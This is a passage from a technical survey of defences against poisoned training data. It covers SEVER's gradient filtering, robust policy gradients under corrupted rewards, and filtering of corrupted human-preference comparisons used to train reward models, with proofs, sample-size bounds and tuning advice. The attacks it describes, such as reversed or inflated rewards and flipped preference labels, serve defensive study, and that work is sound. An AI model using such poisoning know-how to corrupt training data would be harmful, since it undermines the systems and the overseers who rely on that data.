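Per-step filtering requires a weaker assumption about the clean data. SEVER's proof assumes that a single set contains nearly all the examples and has well-behaved gradients at every parameter value. The per-step version needs such a set at each parameter value, but the sets can differ. Suppose the clean data contains 20 groups, each 1% of the total, and each group has extreme gradients only in its own region of parameter space. A per-step filter can ignore whichever 1% is extreme at the current step. SEVER might end up removing all 20%, because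 it never restores an example it has removed.

Filtering at every gradient step repeats work. In the regression example, a per-step filter that starts at w = 0 removes the outliers, estimates the gradient as −w*, and reaches w* in one step of size one. But the outliers are still in the dataset, and each has a gradient of 110w* at w*, so the filter must find them again at every later step. Diakonikolas and colleagues tried discarding removed points permanently and found that few of the later filtering steps removed anything, which was one reason they filtered only after training had finished.

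On large datasets, SEVER computes far fewer gradients than filtering at every step. Suppose there are 100,000 examples and training takes 10,000 steps, each using 100 random examples. Ordinary training computes a million gradients. Filtering the full dataset at every step requires a billion, not counting the work of finding eigenvectors. SEVER with five training runs and five rounds of scoring needs about 5.5 million. SEVER can also use existing optimised software as the base learner, whereas the per-step version has to change the training procedure.

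In federated learning, the server cannot retrain on the clients' data, so a defence such as RandEigen has to filter at every step.

In both approaches, the current parameters depend on the data, so an estimator that is accurate for independent gradients at one fixed point may fail at parameters computed from the same examples. *Robust descent using smoothed multiplicative noise* (2018) points out that reusing the data at each step breaks the independence that Prasad and colleagues need for their error bounds. Their theory therefore uses a fresh batch for every step, so 100 steps would leave 1% of the data for each. They consider the fresh batches a device for the proof and expect that a more complex argument could remove the need for them. SEVER's theory avoids the problem by assuming that its conditions hold at all parameter values at once.

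*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (2019) gives a reason why both methods can work. If two distributions differ in only a small fraction of their mass, and both have bounded gradient variance at all parameter values, then the best parameters for one have nearly the lowest possible loss on the other. An analyst therefore doesn't need to recover the exact clean data. However, this general argument doesn't always give the best possible error.

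### Corrupted rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) learns by acting and receiving rewards. It usually gathers its own training data in episodes, such as conversations or attempts at a task. An adversary who controls some episodes can change both the rewards and what happens after each action.

Zhang and colleagues built a defence called Filtered Policy Gradient for this setting. Many agents repeatedly update their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, to improve it. In the type of update Zhang and colleagues studied, the agent fits a linear regression that predicts future reward from features of the situation and the action, then shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted reward. Filtered Policy Gradient fits this regression with SEVER. Each update collects new episodes, so the list of removed examples does not carry over from one update to the next.

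The adversary can still choose when to attack. If he may corrupt 1% of all episodes, he could corrupt 10% of the episodes in every tenth update and none in the others. SEVER tolerates outliers up to some constant fraction. Only a limited number of updates can exceed that fraction, and the proof allows for the worst possible regression in those.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that the standard method needs no filter when the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, the same range as the average true rewards. The policy then falls short of the best one by order √ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupted episodes. This fits the argument about gradients, since an outlier with bounded features and a bounded reward cannot have a very large gradient. If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the standard method has no such guarantee, while Filtered Policy Gradient falls short by order ε^(1/4). No method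 can guarantee better than order ε. For 1% corruption, these rates are 0.1, 0.32 and 0.01 respectively, ignoring constants that may be large.

They tested a neural-network version on six simulated robot-control tasks with 1% of episodes corrupted. The attack reversed the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. The standard algorithm failed completely on every task, while the filtered one performed about as well as the standard algorithm did without an attack. In a demonstration with a multiplier of 100, a simulated animal trained without the filter learned to run backwards.

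These results are weaker evidence about a more careful adversary. The attacker could adjust only the multiplier, and a larger multiplier also makes the false data easier to detect. On the hardest task, the standard algorithm withstood multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 by itself. The theory does not require the analyst to know ε, but the tested version takes an upper bound on ε as a setting and removes twice that fraction of the time steps over four rounds.

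Memory limits the size of the network. Each update used 25,000 time steps, so a policy with a million parameters would need a 100-gigabyte gradient matrix at four bytes per number. Zhang and colleagues list this memory requirement among the open problems.

### Corrupted human preferences

Developers also train systems on human judgements. People compare two outputs or sequences of actions, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the system learns to produce what the reward model rates highly. Someone who controls some of the comparisons can reverse the choices or alter the recorded behaviour.

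*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a fixed dataset of comparisons. Its basic method applies the filter to features instead of gradients. It takes the difference between the features of the two sequences in each comparison, rescales these differences with a robust covariance estimate, and filters them once. It then fits the reward model by trimming, which repeatedly keeps the fraction 1−ε of comparisons that the current model explains best and refits the model to them.

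Trimming alone can handle reversed choices, but Mandal and colleagues note that it fails when the adversary can also change the features. In the regression attack above, for example, the outliers have only an average loss, so trimming the examples with the highest loss would remove only clean data. A filter on features removes those outliers, and trimming can then handle false labels on ordinary-looking features.

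A reversed choice can do only limited damage in this type of model. The gradient for a comparison is the difference in features multiplied by the error in a predicted probability, and that error is never more than 1. An adversary who can change only the choices cannot create the very large gradients that unlimited rewards allow, so he has to rely on many comparisons whose gradients point in the same direction.

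The guarantees depend on how well the dataset covers the behaviour a good policy might need. With thorough coverage, the final policy's shortfall is nearly proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions, Mandal and colleagues prove rates of ε^(1/4) or √ε, depending on the type of coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) studies the same problem with several agents.

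## What SEVER guarantees for regression and classification

Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a guarantee for SEVER that bounds the gradient of the loss on clean data, not the error in the parameters. A small gradient leads to useful bounds on the loss for regression and linear classification, but it may imply very little about the loss of a neural network.

### The main theorem

The true loss at parameters w is the average loss over the whole clean distribution. The theorem assumes that at least (1−ε)n of the n training examples form a good set, which meets two conditions at every parameter value the analyst allows:

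1. The gradients of the good examples have variance at most σ² in every direction.
2. The average of these gradients is within σ√ε of the gradient of the true loss.

Then, with probability at least 9/10, SEVER returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of the true loss. From this point, moving the parameters in any permitted direction at first lowers the true loss by at most γ + O(σ√ε) per unit of distance.

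Given any set of examples, the base learner must return parameters from which the average loss on those examples falls at a rate of at most γ in any direction. γ is zero if the analyst solves a least-squares problem exactly, and larger if she stops gradient descent early. Training for longer can reduce γ, but not the σ√ε term, which is due to the outliers. Under these assumptions no method can improve on the order √ε, because mean estimation is a special case with the same limit.

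The number of parameters d does not appear in the bound. It matters only through the second condition, which requires enough data for the average gradient in the sample to match the true one.

### The proof in outline

In each round, SEVER either removes examples or stops. The proof covers the two cases separately.

SEVER removes examples when the average score exceeds 12σ². The proof requires this rule rather than the one in the pseudocode. The random threshold removes examples in proportion to their scores, so the outliers must account for at least half of the total score. Let h be the distance, along the top singular vector, between the average gradient of the remaining good examples and that of all remaining examples. As long as most of the good examples remain, their variance is at most 2σ², so their average score is at most 2σ² + h².

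- If h² is below 4σ², the good examples score less than 6σ² on average. That is less than half of the overall average, so the outliers hold more than half of the total.
- If h² is at least 4σ², the good examples score at most 1.5h² on average. The outliers must balance them on the other side of the overall average. If there are k good examples for every outlier, the outliers lie kh away on average and score at least k²h². Their total score is therefore at least k/1.5 times that of the good examples, which is enough whenever k is 1.5 or more.

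When SEVER stops, the variance of the remaining gradients is at most 12σ² in every direction. The remaining set lacks some examples from the good set and still contains some outliers. Both groups are small, and the gradients in both sets have bounded variance, so each group can shift the average gradient by only O(σ√ε). The base learner has found a γ-approximate critical point for the remaining examples, and adding these errors to γ gives the theorem's bound.

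The proof must also show that SEVER does not delete too many good examples. The number of outliers still present plus the number of good examples missing starts at no more than εn. The supermartingale argument for the ordinary filter shows that this count exceeds 10εn with probability at most 1/10. If the count stays at or below 10εn, SEVER removes at most 11εn examples in total.

### How loose the constants are

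The first half of the proof assumes that at least two thirds of the examples remain, while the second half allows SEVER to remove 11εn of them. Both hold only if 11ε is at most one third, so the proof as written covers outlier fractions up to about 3%. If the analyst accepts a success probability of two thirds, the same argument limits the removals to 4εn and covers outlier fractions up to about 8%. Both limits are below the 9.1% outlier fraction in the previous section's regression attack.

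The O(σ√ε) term also omits a substantial constant factor. With 1% outliers, σ√ε is 0.1σ, but working through the proof with explicit numbers gives a bound of 0.78σ.

The stopping limit of 12σ² is too high to stop that regression attack. The clean gradients had variance 2 at w = 0, so the limit would be 24, but the average score was only 11.8. SEVER would therefore have kept every outlier and returned a model that always predicts zero. With 1% outliers, the adversary could no longer reduce the model to zero but could still shrink its parameters by 49% without exceeding the limit. Protection against such attacks requires a lower limit than the one used in the proof.

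### From a small gradient to a small loss

A loss is convex if its slope along any straight line never decreases. For a convex loss, a bound on the slope also bounds the excess loss, the amount by which the true loss exceeds its lowest possible value. The excess loss is at most the slope at SEVER's answer times the distance to the best parameters, so it is O((σ√ε + γ)r) if the permitted region has radius r.

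The bound improves if the loss is ξ-strongly convex, meaning that its slope rises by at least ξ per unit of distance. If the best parameters lie inside the region, the slope there is zero. If the slope at SEVER's answer has size δ, the best parameters are then within δ/ξ of it, and the excess loss is at most about δ²/ξ, which gives O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ). With 1% outliers, σ = 1 and γ = 0, and ignoring constants, the bound on the excess loss is 1 for a convex loss on a region of radius 10 and 0.02 for a strongly convex loss with ξ = 0.5. Reducing the outliers to 0.25% halves the first bound and divides the second by four.

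For squared loss, σ itself grows with the region, so Diakonikolas and colleagues run SEVER several times on shrinking regions. Suppose that the features are standard Gaussian, the label noise has variance 1, and 0.1% of the examples are outliers. The analyst starts with a ball of radius 10 that contains the best parameters:

1. Parameters in the ball may be 20 units from the best ones. The clean gradients there have variance 1 + 2 × 20² = 801, so σ is about 28.
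2. With the proof's constants, the gradient at SEVER's answer is at most 0.24σ, or 6.7. Since ξ is 1 in this problem, the best parameters lie within 6.7 units of the answer.
3. The next run searches a ball of radius 6.7 around that answer, with a smaller σ and a lower stopping limit.

The next radii are 4.5 and 3.0, and they approach 0.32. The formula without constants would give 0.03. The method requires ξ to be large enough compared with √ε times the rate at which σ grows with distance. With 1% outliers, the first run would guarantee only that the best parameters lie within 22 units, so the region would not shrink.

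### Least squares

For linear regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues assume that each clean label equals w*·x plus independent noise with mean zero. They also limit the fourth moments of the features, which are the averages of (v·x)⁴ in every direction v. Limiting only the variance would not be enough, because the gradient is the prediction error times the features. Away from w*, the error also grows with the features, so the variance of the gradient involves fourth powers. According to *Robust Regression Revisited* (Jambulapati, Li and colleagues, 2021), the 2020 paper *Robust Linear Regression* proved that, with bounded variance alone, no method can make the error shrink as a power of ε.

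If the noise has variance 1 and the features vary by a reasonable amount in every direction, the parameters SEVER returns are within O(√ε) of w*. The proof requires on the order of d⁵/ε² examples. With 500 features and 1% outliers, that is about 3 × 10¹⁷ examples, while the synthetic regression in the paper's experiments used 5,000.

The power of five comes from how the proof controls the fourth moments. The proof discards the few examples with very long feature vectors, then requires the sample to match the clean distribution's tail probabilities to within ε/d² in every direction at once. Matching them to within t takes about d/t² examples, and setting t = ε/d² gives d⁵/ε². Later proofs need far fewer examples, so the requirement is due more to the proof method than to the difficulty of the problem.

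### Features with unequal variances

The guarantee for least squares gets weaker if the features vary much less in some directions than in others. The condition number κ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. Later papers usually measure the prediction error, the typical difference between the fitted model's predictions and the true model's on fresh clean data. According to Jambulapati and colleagues, SEVER and the per-step filtering of Prasad and colleagues both have prediction error of order κ√ε when the noise has variance 1. Both methods also require εκ² to be below some constant. Ignoring constants, this limits the outliers to about 1% if κ is 10 and about 0.01% if κ is 100.

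Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) explain the source of this limit in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*. Suppose the largest variance is 1 and the current parameters are a distance r from the best ones. A robust estimate of the gradient then has an error of about r√ε. But if the parameters are wrong in the direction of least variance, the true gradient has length only r/κ. Unless √ε is smaller than 1/κ, the error can exceed the gradient, and descent may make no progress.

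Jambulapati and colleagues improved on these results in two ways. They sped up per-step filtering with an accelerated form of gradient descent, which needs about √κ steps instead of κ and has the same error. They also designed a variant of SEVER that alternates between fitting and filtering and measures distances by their effect on predictions. Its error is of order √(κε), and it only needs εκ, rather than εκ², to be below a constant. It calls the base learner about 1/ε times, ignoring logarithmic factors, so with 1% outliers it would fit the model about a hundred times.

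Other methods avoid κ. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) and *Robust Linear Regression* both use the sum-of-squares method, which solves very large semidefinite programs. Jambulapati and colleagues consider this method impractical in high dimensions. *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) achieves a nearly optimal error for Gaussian features.

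The table compares the guarantees for Gaussian features and noise of variance 1, mostly as Adil and colleagues report them. The example has 500 features, 1% outliers and κ = 4. Its sample sizes omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Prediction error | Must be below a constant | Examples needed | Error and examples in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVER | κ√ε | εκ² | d⁵/ε² | 0.40; 3 × 10¹⁷ |
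| Jambulapati and colleagues, accelerated descent | κ√ε | εκ² | d/ε | 0.40; 50,000 |
| Jambulapati and colleagues, variant of SEVER | √(κε) | εκ | d²/ε³ + d/ε⁴ | 0.20; 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Adil and colleagues | √(κε) | εκ | d/ε⁴ | 0.20; 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Klivans, Kothari and Meka | √ε | ε | d²/ε² | 0.10; 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| *Robust Linear Regression* | ε^(3/4) | ε | d²/ε² | 0.03; 2.5 × 10⁹ |
| Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart | ε·log(1/ε) | ε | d²/ε² | 0.05; 2.5 × 10⁹ |

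Adil and colleagues use the same algorithm as the variant of SEVER and improve only the analysis. The proof has to show that fourth-order averages of the features stay bounded in all directions at once. The earlier proof used a general inequality that fails with probability about e^(−n/d) in each direction, so it needed about d² examples to cover all directions. For Gaussian features, the new proof reduces this probability to about e^(−n), so a number of examples proportional to d is enough.

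The requirement d/ε⁴ is smaller than d²/ε² only if d exceeds 1/ε², which with 1% outliers means more than 10,000 features. With fewer features, the methods in the last three rows need fewer examples and have smaller errors, although they take much longer to run.

### Whether the dependence on κ is avoidable

With about d² examples, an analyst can remove the dependence on κ by estimating the clean covariance robustly and rescaling the features so that κ is close to 1. Adil and colleagues found evidence that no fast method does equally well with fewer examples.

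Their first lower bound applies when εκ is below a constant and concerns statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through averages. To achieve an error much smaller than √(κε), such an algorithm must make either exponentially many queries or one so precise that answering it takes about d² examples. The bound extends a result by Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart for constant κ. It is informative only if ε shrinks no faster than 1/log d and κ grows slowly.

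The second lower bound applies when εκ is large. In that range, none of the fast methods that need only about d examples has any guarantee, and Adil and colleagues know of no efficient method that provably beats always predicting zero with fewer than about ε²d² examples. Their bound covers tests that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, which include many eigenvalue methods. These tests need at least about min(dε²κ², ε²d²) examples to detect a linear relationship. With 10,000 features, κ = 100 and 10% outliers, both terms equal one million, or 100 examples per feature.

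In the hard case behind this result, the clean features have very little variance along one hidden direction v, and the labels depend only on v. The adversary adds outliers with a large variance along v and the opposite correlation with the labels. The combined data then has the same means, variances and correlations as data with no relationship between features and labels. SEVER relies on outliers inflating a variance, but these outliers only raise the variance along v to the level of every other direction.

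### Hinge and logistic loss

Hinge loss, used by support vector machines, and logistic loss are convex but not strongly convex. For both, the proof for SEVER requires about d·log(d/ε)/ε examples. With 500 features (d = 500) and 1% outliers (ε = 0.01), this is about 540,000 examples, compared with 3 × 10¹⁷ for least squares.

The requirement is so much lower because the gradients cannot grow with the prediction error. The gradient of the hinge loss is either zero or −yx, and the gradient of the logistic loss is x times a number between −1 and 1. If the features have limited variance, so do the gradients, whatever the parameters are. Diakonikolas and colleagues still could not show that the average gradient is accurate at every parameter value, as their main theorem requires. They instead required an accurate average gradient at the best parameters and an accurate average loss at all parameter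 values.

The excess hinge loss is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 for 1% outliers. This is considerable, since a classifier with all its parameters at zero has a hinge loss of 1. Halving the bound requires cutting the fraction of outliers by a factor of 16. For logistic loss, the bound has an extra factor of √log(1/ε), which is about 2.1 for 1% outliers.

The fourth root appears because the best classifier may have very long parameters, while the bound for convex losses grows with the radius of the region searched. Diakonikolas and colleagues search only a ball of radius r = ε^(−1/4), which makes the convex bound r√ε = ε^(1/4). Shortening the best parameters to fit inside the ball raises the hinge loss only on examples within about ε^(1/4) of the boundary between the two classes. If few clean examples lie that close to any such boundary, the increase in loss from this restriction is also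 of order ε^(1/4).

Word counts do not satisfy this last assumption. If a word is absent from 95% of emails, 95% of the points lie exactly on the plane where its count is zero. An analyst does not need the assumption if she knows that some good classifier has a parameter vector of length at most r. The excess loss is then of order (1+r)√ε, which is also better than ε^(1/4) when r is small.

Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a low average loss on clean data guarantees a low error rate on that data, but not a correct answer for any particular input.

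Jambulapati and colleagues also studied these two losses, adding a ridge penalty of strength μ to make them strongly convex. For logistic loss on features with variance at most 1, their accelerated method uses about d/ε examples to get within O(√ε/μ) of the best penalised parameters, provided ε is at most a constant times μ². The general argument gives the same distance, δ/ξ with ξ = μ, so the improvement is mainly in speed. The slope of the hinge loss changes abruptly, so they first replace it with a smooth approximation.

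### Critical points of neural networks

SEVER's main theorem does not assume that the loss is convex, so it formally covers neural networks. But a network's loss can have critical points that are poor solutions, even on clean data.

The smallest example is a network with two parameters, a and b, that predicts abx for an input x. Suppose the correct label is x and the inputs have variance 1, so the average loss is ½(ab − 1)². The loss is zero whenever ab = 1. At a = b = 0 the loss is ½, but every example, clean or poisoned, has zero gradient. All the scores are therefore zero, and SEVER would accept this useless model. Ordinary training is unlikely to stop at this point, because increasing a and b together lowers the loss, but the theorem does not rule it out.

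At a second-order critical point, the loss must also not curve downwards in any direction, which excludes a = b = 0. *Robust Second-Order Nonconvex Optimization and Its Application to Low Rank Matrix Sensing* (Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024) lists several non-convex problems in which every second-order critical point is a best solution. The list includes filling in the missing entries of a matrix and recovering a signal from measurements that lack phase information, but not neural networks in general.

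Outliers can destroy this property. Li and colleagues cite work on matrix completion showing that an adversary can create bad second-order critical points just by revealing additional, correct entries of the matrix.

Their own method robustly estimates both the gradient and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. It finds points where the gradient is at most O(σ_g√ε) and the downward curvature is at most O(σ_H√ε), where σ_g and σ_H limit the spread of the clean gradients and Hessians. An earlier approach robustly estimated only the gradients, and it limited the downward curvature only to order (εD)^(1/5) for a model with D parameters. With a million parameters and 1% outliers (ε = 0.01), (εD)^(1/5) is about 6.3, while √ε is 0.1.

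The new method needs about D²/ε examples, or 10¹⁴ for the million-parameter model. Li and colleagues give evidence that efficient methods cannot avoid the D² factor in low-rank matrix sensing, where the analyst recovers a matrix from weighted sums of its entries. Their method recovers the matrix exactly if the clean measurements contain no noise, even when the adversary corrupts both the weights and the sums. However, the fraction of outliers it tolerates falls with the cube of the matrix's rank.

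SEVER's first-order guarantee also requires more data than most networks are trained on. The general sample-size bound is at least of order d/ε, so a network with a million parameters, trained on data with 1% outliers, would need at least on the order of 100 million examples. With fewer examples than parameters, a network can often fit every training example exactly, including those with false labels. If it does so under squared loss, all the gradients are zero and SEVER removes nothing.

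## Choosing the settings and reading the scores

The proofs take several numbers as given, but an analyst has to choose them. The first is ε, her upper limit on the fraction of outliers.

### The assumed outlier fraction

Assuming too low an ε causes different problems in different versions of the method. If an analyst removes a fixed share of the data, she will stop while outliers remain. If she uses the stopping limit in the published filter code, 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), the limit will be too strict. At ε = 1%, the limit is 1.14. In 400 dimensions, even clean Gaussian data exceeds this limit with fewer than about 90,000 points, so the filter keeps deleting good data.

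Assuming too high an ε may do little harm. Anderson and Phillips tested mean estimators on 500 clean points in 500 dimensions, varying ε from 0 to 45%. The filter stayed about as accurate as the ordinary mean, because their version has a stopping limit that does not depend on ε, and clean data rarely exceeds it. Two methods that always discard a fraction of the data determined by ε became much less accurate as ε rose. On poisoned data, the best methods also performed about the same whatever the ε, as long as it was at least the true fraction. An analyst who tests the eigenvalue before removing anything can therefore guess high.

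A practitioner can sometimes use how she collected the data to limit the fraction an attacker could control. If a dataset has 100,000 examples and no account may contribute more than 20, an attacker with 100 accounts controls at most 2%. With 1,000 accounts, which is realistic for a spammer, he could control 20%. She can also trace a random sample of examples back to their sources. If she checks 300 and all are genuine, she can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the whole dataset is false. This works only if tracing an example reveals whether it is genuine, since false examples may look normal.

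Jain and colleagues designed their conversion method because, they say, tight upper limits on ε are not available in practice. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions via ℓ₀ Minimization* (2020) avoids ε in another way, by having the analyst choose how much error she will tolerate. Anderson and Phillips tested a related method that keeps as many points as it can without exceeding a variance limit. It was slightly less accurate than the filter and took about 20 minutes on 500 points in 500 dimensions, while the filter took 0.2 seconds.

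### What a trusted sample adds

A small set of trusted examples, known to be clean, makes several of these choices easier. The analyst can compute the trusted examples' gradients at the fitted parameters and score them along the same direction as the training data. Suppose a fraction a of the training examples and a fraction b of the trusted ones score above some level. If the trusted examples are typical of clean data, at least (a − b)/(1 − b) of the training set must be poisoned.

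In the regression attack described earlier, with 5,000 clean examples and 500 outliers, each outlier scores 100. About 9.8% of the training examples score above 50, but only about 0.8% of trusted examples would. The formula gives 9.1%, which is the true fraction of outliers in the training set.

In general the formula gives only a lower limit, because it misses outliers with low scores. A model also tends to fit its own training examples more closely than new ones, which makes the trusted scores too high and the estimate too low. With only 100 trusted examples, b would also be very unreliable.

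Trusted data also helps in choosing the base learner's settings. In the SEVER experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on large parameters using the uncorrupted data, then kept it fixed. A defender with only poisoned data would have to tune the penalty on examples that the adversary may have chosen to mislead her.

### When to stop and where to cut

When Diakonikolas and colleagues first tested the filter on means and covariances, a straightforward implementation removed no outliers in many realistic cases because many of its steps were too conservative.

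For example, suppose 5% of a very large sample sits 3.5 units from the true mean along v, and the inliers are standard Gaussian. The variance along v is 1.53, above the limit of 1.45, so the filter should act. The outliers are 3.3 units from the shifted mean. The version of the filter with a tail-bound cutoff subtracts 0.5 units for possible error in that mean, so T is about 2.8. It removes points only if more than 8e^(−T²/2) of the sample, or 14%, lies at least as far out as the outliers. Only about 5% does, and no other cutoff satisfies the rule, so the filter cannot remove anything.

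Their remedy, called adaptive tail bounding, adjusts how quickly the bound falls with distance. The analyst runs the filter with an initial guess and counts the points it would remove. She then makes the bound stricter or looser and tries again, until the filter removes between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data. In the example, multiplying the exponent by 1.3 lowers the required share from 14% to about 4%. The filter then removes all the outliers and about 0.1% of the data in inliers. (The published description appears to reverse the direction of the search. A bound that falls faster makes the filter remove more points.)

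Diakonikolas and colleagues report that this improved accuracy drastically, especially for covariances. But if an analyst tunes the bound until the filter removes about εn points, the bound no longer protects clean data. The filter will then remove roughly εn points in every round it runs, so she depends on the stopping limit to prevent unnecessary rounds.

Anderson and Phillips recommend a limit of

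(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

for Gaussian inliers with variance 1, where t is a safety margin that they set to 10. With 500 points in 500 dimensions and 10% outliers, this gives 6.0, while the older formula gives 1.69. Clean data of that size has a top eigenvalue of about 4. In their test, the filter with the older limit had an error of 13.5, far worse than the 2.5 of the ordinary mean. An average of only three clean points would do about as well. The new limit reduced the error to 1.07. Quantum entropy scoring failed in the same way and improved just as much.

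The limit also works only if the analyst has scaled the data correctly. If the clean standard deviation is 1 but she estimates it as 0.8, the rescaled clean data has variance 1.56 and exceeds a limit of 1.45 however many points she has. Anderson and Phillips found that one robust estimate of scale was often too low and made the filter fail catastrophically. They preferred the plain average squared distance from the mean, divided by d. This estimate tends to be too high, but discarding extreme points first reduces the error.

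No formula gives the right limit for SEVER, because the variance of clean gradients depends on the model and its current parameters. An analyst with trusted data can compare the top eigenvalue of the trusted gradients with that of the gradients from an equally large random subset of the training data. Equal sizes matter because smaller samples have higher top eigenvalues.

### Removing a fixed share in each round

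In the SEVER experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simplified version of the algorithm that doesn't require choosing a limit. It trains the model, removes the fraction p of examples with the highest scores, and repeats this for r rounds.

The SEVER experiments on ridge regression used r = 4 and p = ε/2, which removes about 2ε of the data. If ε is correct, at least half of the removed examples must be clean, even when the scores are perfect. The extra removals allow for clean examples that score higher than outliers.

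In the regression attack with 5,000 clean examples and 500 outliers, setting ε to 10% makes SEVER remove 275 examples per round. In the first round, about 8 extreme clean examples score higher than the outliers, so SEVER removes 267 outliers and leaves 233. The retrained model is still poor, but the remaining outliers now score about 380 instead of 100, because fewer of them counterbalance the same clean data. The second round removes all of them and 42 clean examples. The last two rounds remove 550 more clean examples for no benefit. In total, SEVER discards 12% of the clean data, which does no harm here because 4,400 examples are plenty for 500 parameters.

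Classification needs a different p. The SEVER experiments removed examples separately from each class, and the adversary might put all his outliers in the smaller one. If n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples, the fraction removed from each class per round is

p = (n₊ + n₋)/min(n₊, n₋) × ε/r.

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 emails is 29% spam and ε is 3%. There may be 300 outliers, and if all of them are labelled spam, they make up 10.3% of the 2,900 emails in that class. With two rounds, p is 5.2%, so each round removes 150 emails labelled spam and 367 labelled legitimate. With three rounds, p is 3.4%. Either way, SEVER removes about 10% of the data, or 1,034 emails, to catch at most 300 outliers. Without the adjustment for class sizes, it would remove only 87 emails from the spam class, and at least 213 outliers would survive.

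The formula leaves no margin for error in the smaller class. If 20 genuine spam emails score higher than the outliers, they are removed instead and 20 outliers remain. The formula also becomes unusable when one class is rare. If only 5% of the emails were spam, the same ε of 3% would require removing 60% of every class. An analyst with such data needs a separate upper limit for each class, based on who could have added examples to it.

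The theorem for SEVER does not cover this simplified version. Its proof relies on a random threshold that, on average, removes at least as many outliers as clean examples, but the class formula may remove 734 clean emails for 300 outliers. The proof also assumes that the algorithm stops only when the gradients have low variance. After a fixed number of rounds, the variance may still be high, so the analyst should compute it before using the model.

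### Centring, scaling and separate classes

The scores depend on how the analyst prepares the features, because the gradients are computed from them. Suppose one feature in a linear regression has mean 10 and variance 1, and the prediction errors have variance 1 and are independent of the features. The gradients then have a variance of about 101 along that feature, compared with 1 along a similar feature with mean zero. The top singular vector will point along the uncentred feature, so outliers that raise the variance to 50 in another direction will get low scores.

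Subtracting the mean of each feature solves this, but outliers can shift the ordinary mean. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore estimated the mean with the filter for means before subtracting it, which noticeably reduced the error on a drug-discovery dataset. Scaling every feature to variance 1 helped slightly on synthetic regression data. Neither step made much difference for the classifiers, so they omitted both in those experiments.

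Scaling matters most when features have different units. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the variance of its gradient by 10,000 for the same prediction errors. A few extreme outliers can inflate the standard deviation, so rescaling by it is risky. The interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the values, is much harder to manipulate.

In classification, scores computed on both classes together can mostly reflect which class an example belongs to. With hinge loss, an example that violates the margin has gradient −yx, so the gradients of the two classes tend to point in different directions. If the classes' average gradients are 6 units apart and 29% of the examples belong to one class, the gap adds 0.29 × 0.71 × 36, or about 7.4, to the variance along the line between the averages.

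Diakonikolas and colleagues found that centring the gradients and removing examples separately for each class improved performance. Their published code includes a routine that runs the chosen filter on one class at a time. It compares each example with others with the same label, so a legitimate email that an attacker has labelled as spam has to resemble spam to avoid detection. But sampling noise is greater in smaller groups. For 1,000-dimensional Gaussian gradients with variance 1, it raises the top eigenvalue to 1.7 with all 10,000 emails but to 2.5 with the 2,900 in the spam class.

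### Outliers that appear only after retraining

With hinge loss, outliers that the current model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin have zero gradient, so SEVER may miss them until it removes other outliers and retrains the model.

Diakonikolas and colleagues illustrate this with histograms of the scores from three successive rounds on poisoned spam data. In the first histogram, some outliers have extremely high scores, while others are hidden among the clean examples near zero. After SEVER removes the high-scoring outliers and retrains, some of the hidden ones move into the tail. In the third histogram, almost all the remaining outliers have high scores.

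In 6 of 48 attacks at ε = 3%, two rounds left the classifier with a much higher error than usual, and three rounds fixed the problem. The improvement came from retraining once more rather than from removing more points in total, since p is smaller when there are more rounds.

To see why, suppose the 300 outliers in the spam class form three groups of 100, and each group becomes visible only after the previous one has been removed. Two rounds of 150 removals remove the first two groups and 100 clean emails. The third group becomes visible only in the final model, after the last round of removals. Three rounds of 100 remove all the outliers and no clean emails. One round of 300 would be worst, leaving 200 outliers in the data.

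Each extra round requires another training run. Small models take little compute to retrain, so an analyst can use many rounds with a small p and check whether new high scores keep appearing.

### Warning signs

The published histograms show outliers in red and clean examples in blue, but a defender doesn't know which points are which. She has to judge from the shape of the score distribution, how it changes between rounds, and the scores of any trusted examples she has.

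A high score does not prove that an example is false. Diakonikolas and colleagues added artificial noise points to genetic data from about 1,400 Europeans and ran the covariance filter on the result. It removed most of the noise but also some real people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people in the dataset were from Turkey. The filter is designed for data in which any group of up to εn points may be false, so it cannot distinguish a small, unusual group of genuine examples from an attack. The analyst needs to check where the removed examples came from.

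| Warning sign | Likely causes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The scores have no gap or heavy tail | Few outliers, masked outliers, or outliers below the noise floor | Compare with trusted examples; remove a small share, retrain and score again |
| The eigenvalue is above the limit, but the filter removes nothing | The tail bound is too cautious | Tune the bound to the data or use a random threshold |
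| The top eigenvalue does not fall, and its direction stays the same | Clean data varies widely in that direction | Rescale using trusted data; check whether the scores fall off smoothly |
| The top eigenvalue does not fall, and its direction keeps changing | Outliers in many directions, or sampling noise | Compare the eigenvalue with (1 + √(d/n))² for rescaled data; try quantum entropy scores |
| A new cluster of high scores appears after retraining | Masking | Use more rounds and a smaller p |
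| A version with a stopping limit removes several times 2εn points | An unlucky random draw, too low an ε, too strict a limit, or an underestimated scale | Run it again; if the result is similar, check the limit and the scaling |
| Most removals come from one natural subgroup | A rare but genuine group, or an attacker imitating it | Check the sources by hand; score the subgroup separately if it is large enough |
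| Error on trusted data rises after a round | The filter is removing useful clean examples | Restore the last round's removals and reduce p |

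## Tests on poisoned regression and classification data

Diakonikolas and colleagues published the first tests of the filter in 2017. They began with synthetic data, for which they knew the true mean and covariance and could measure the damage exactly.

### Synthetic means and covariances

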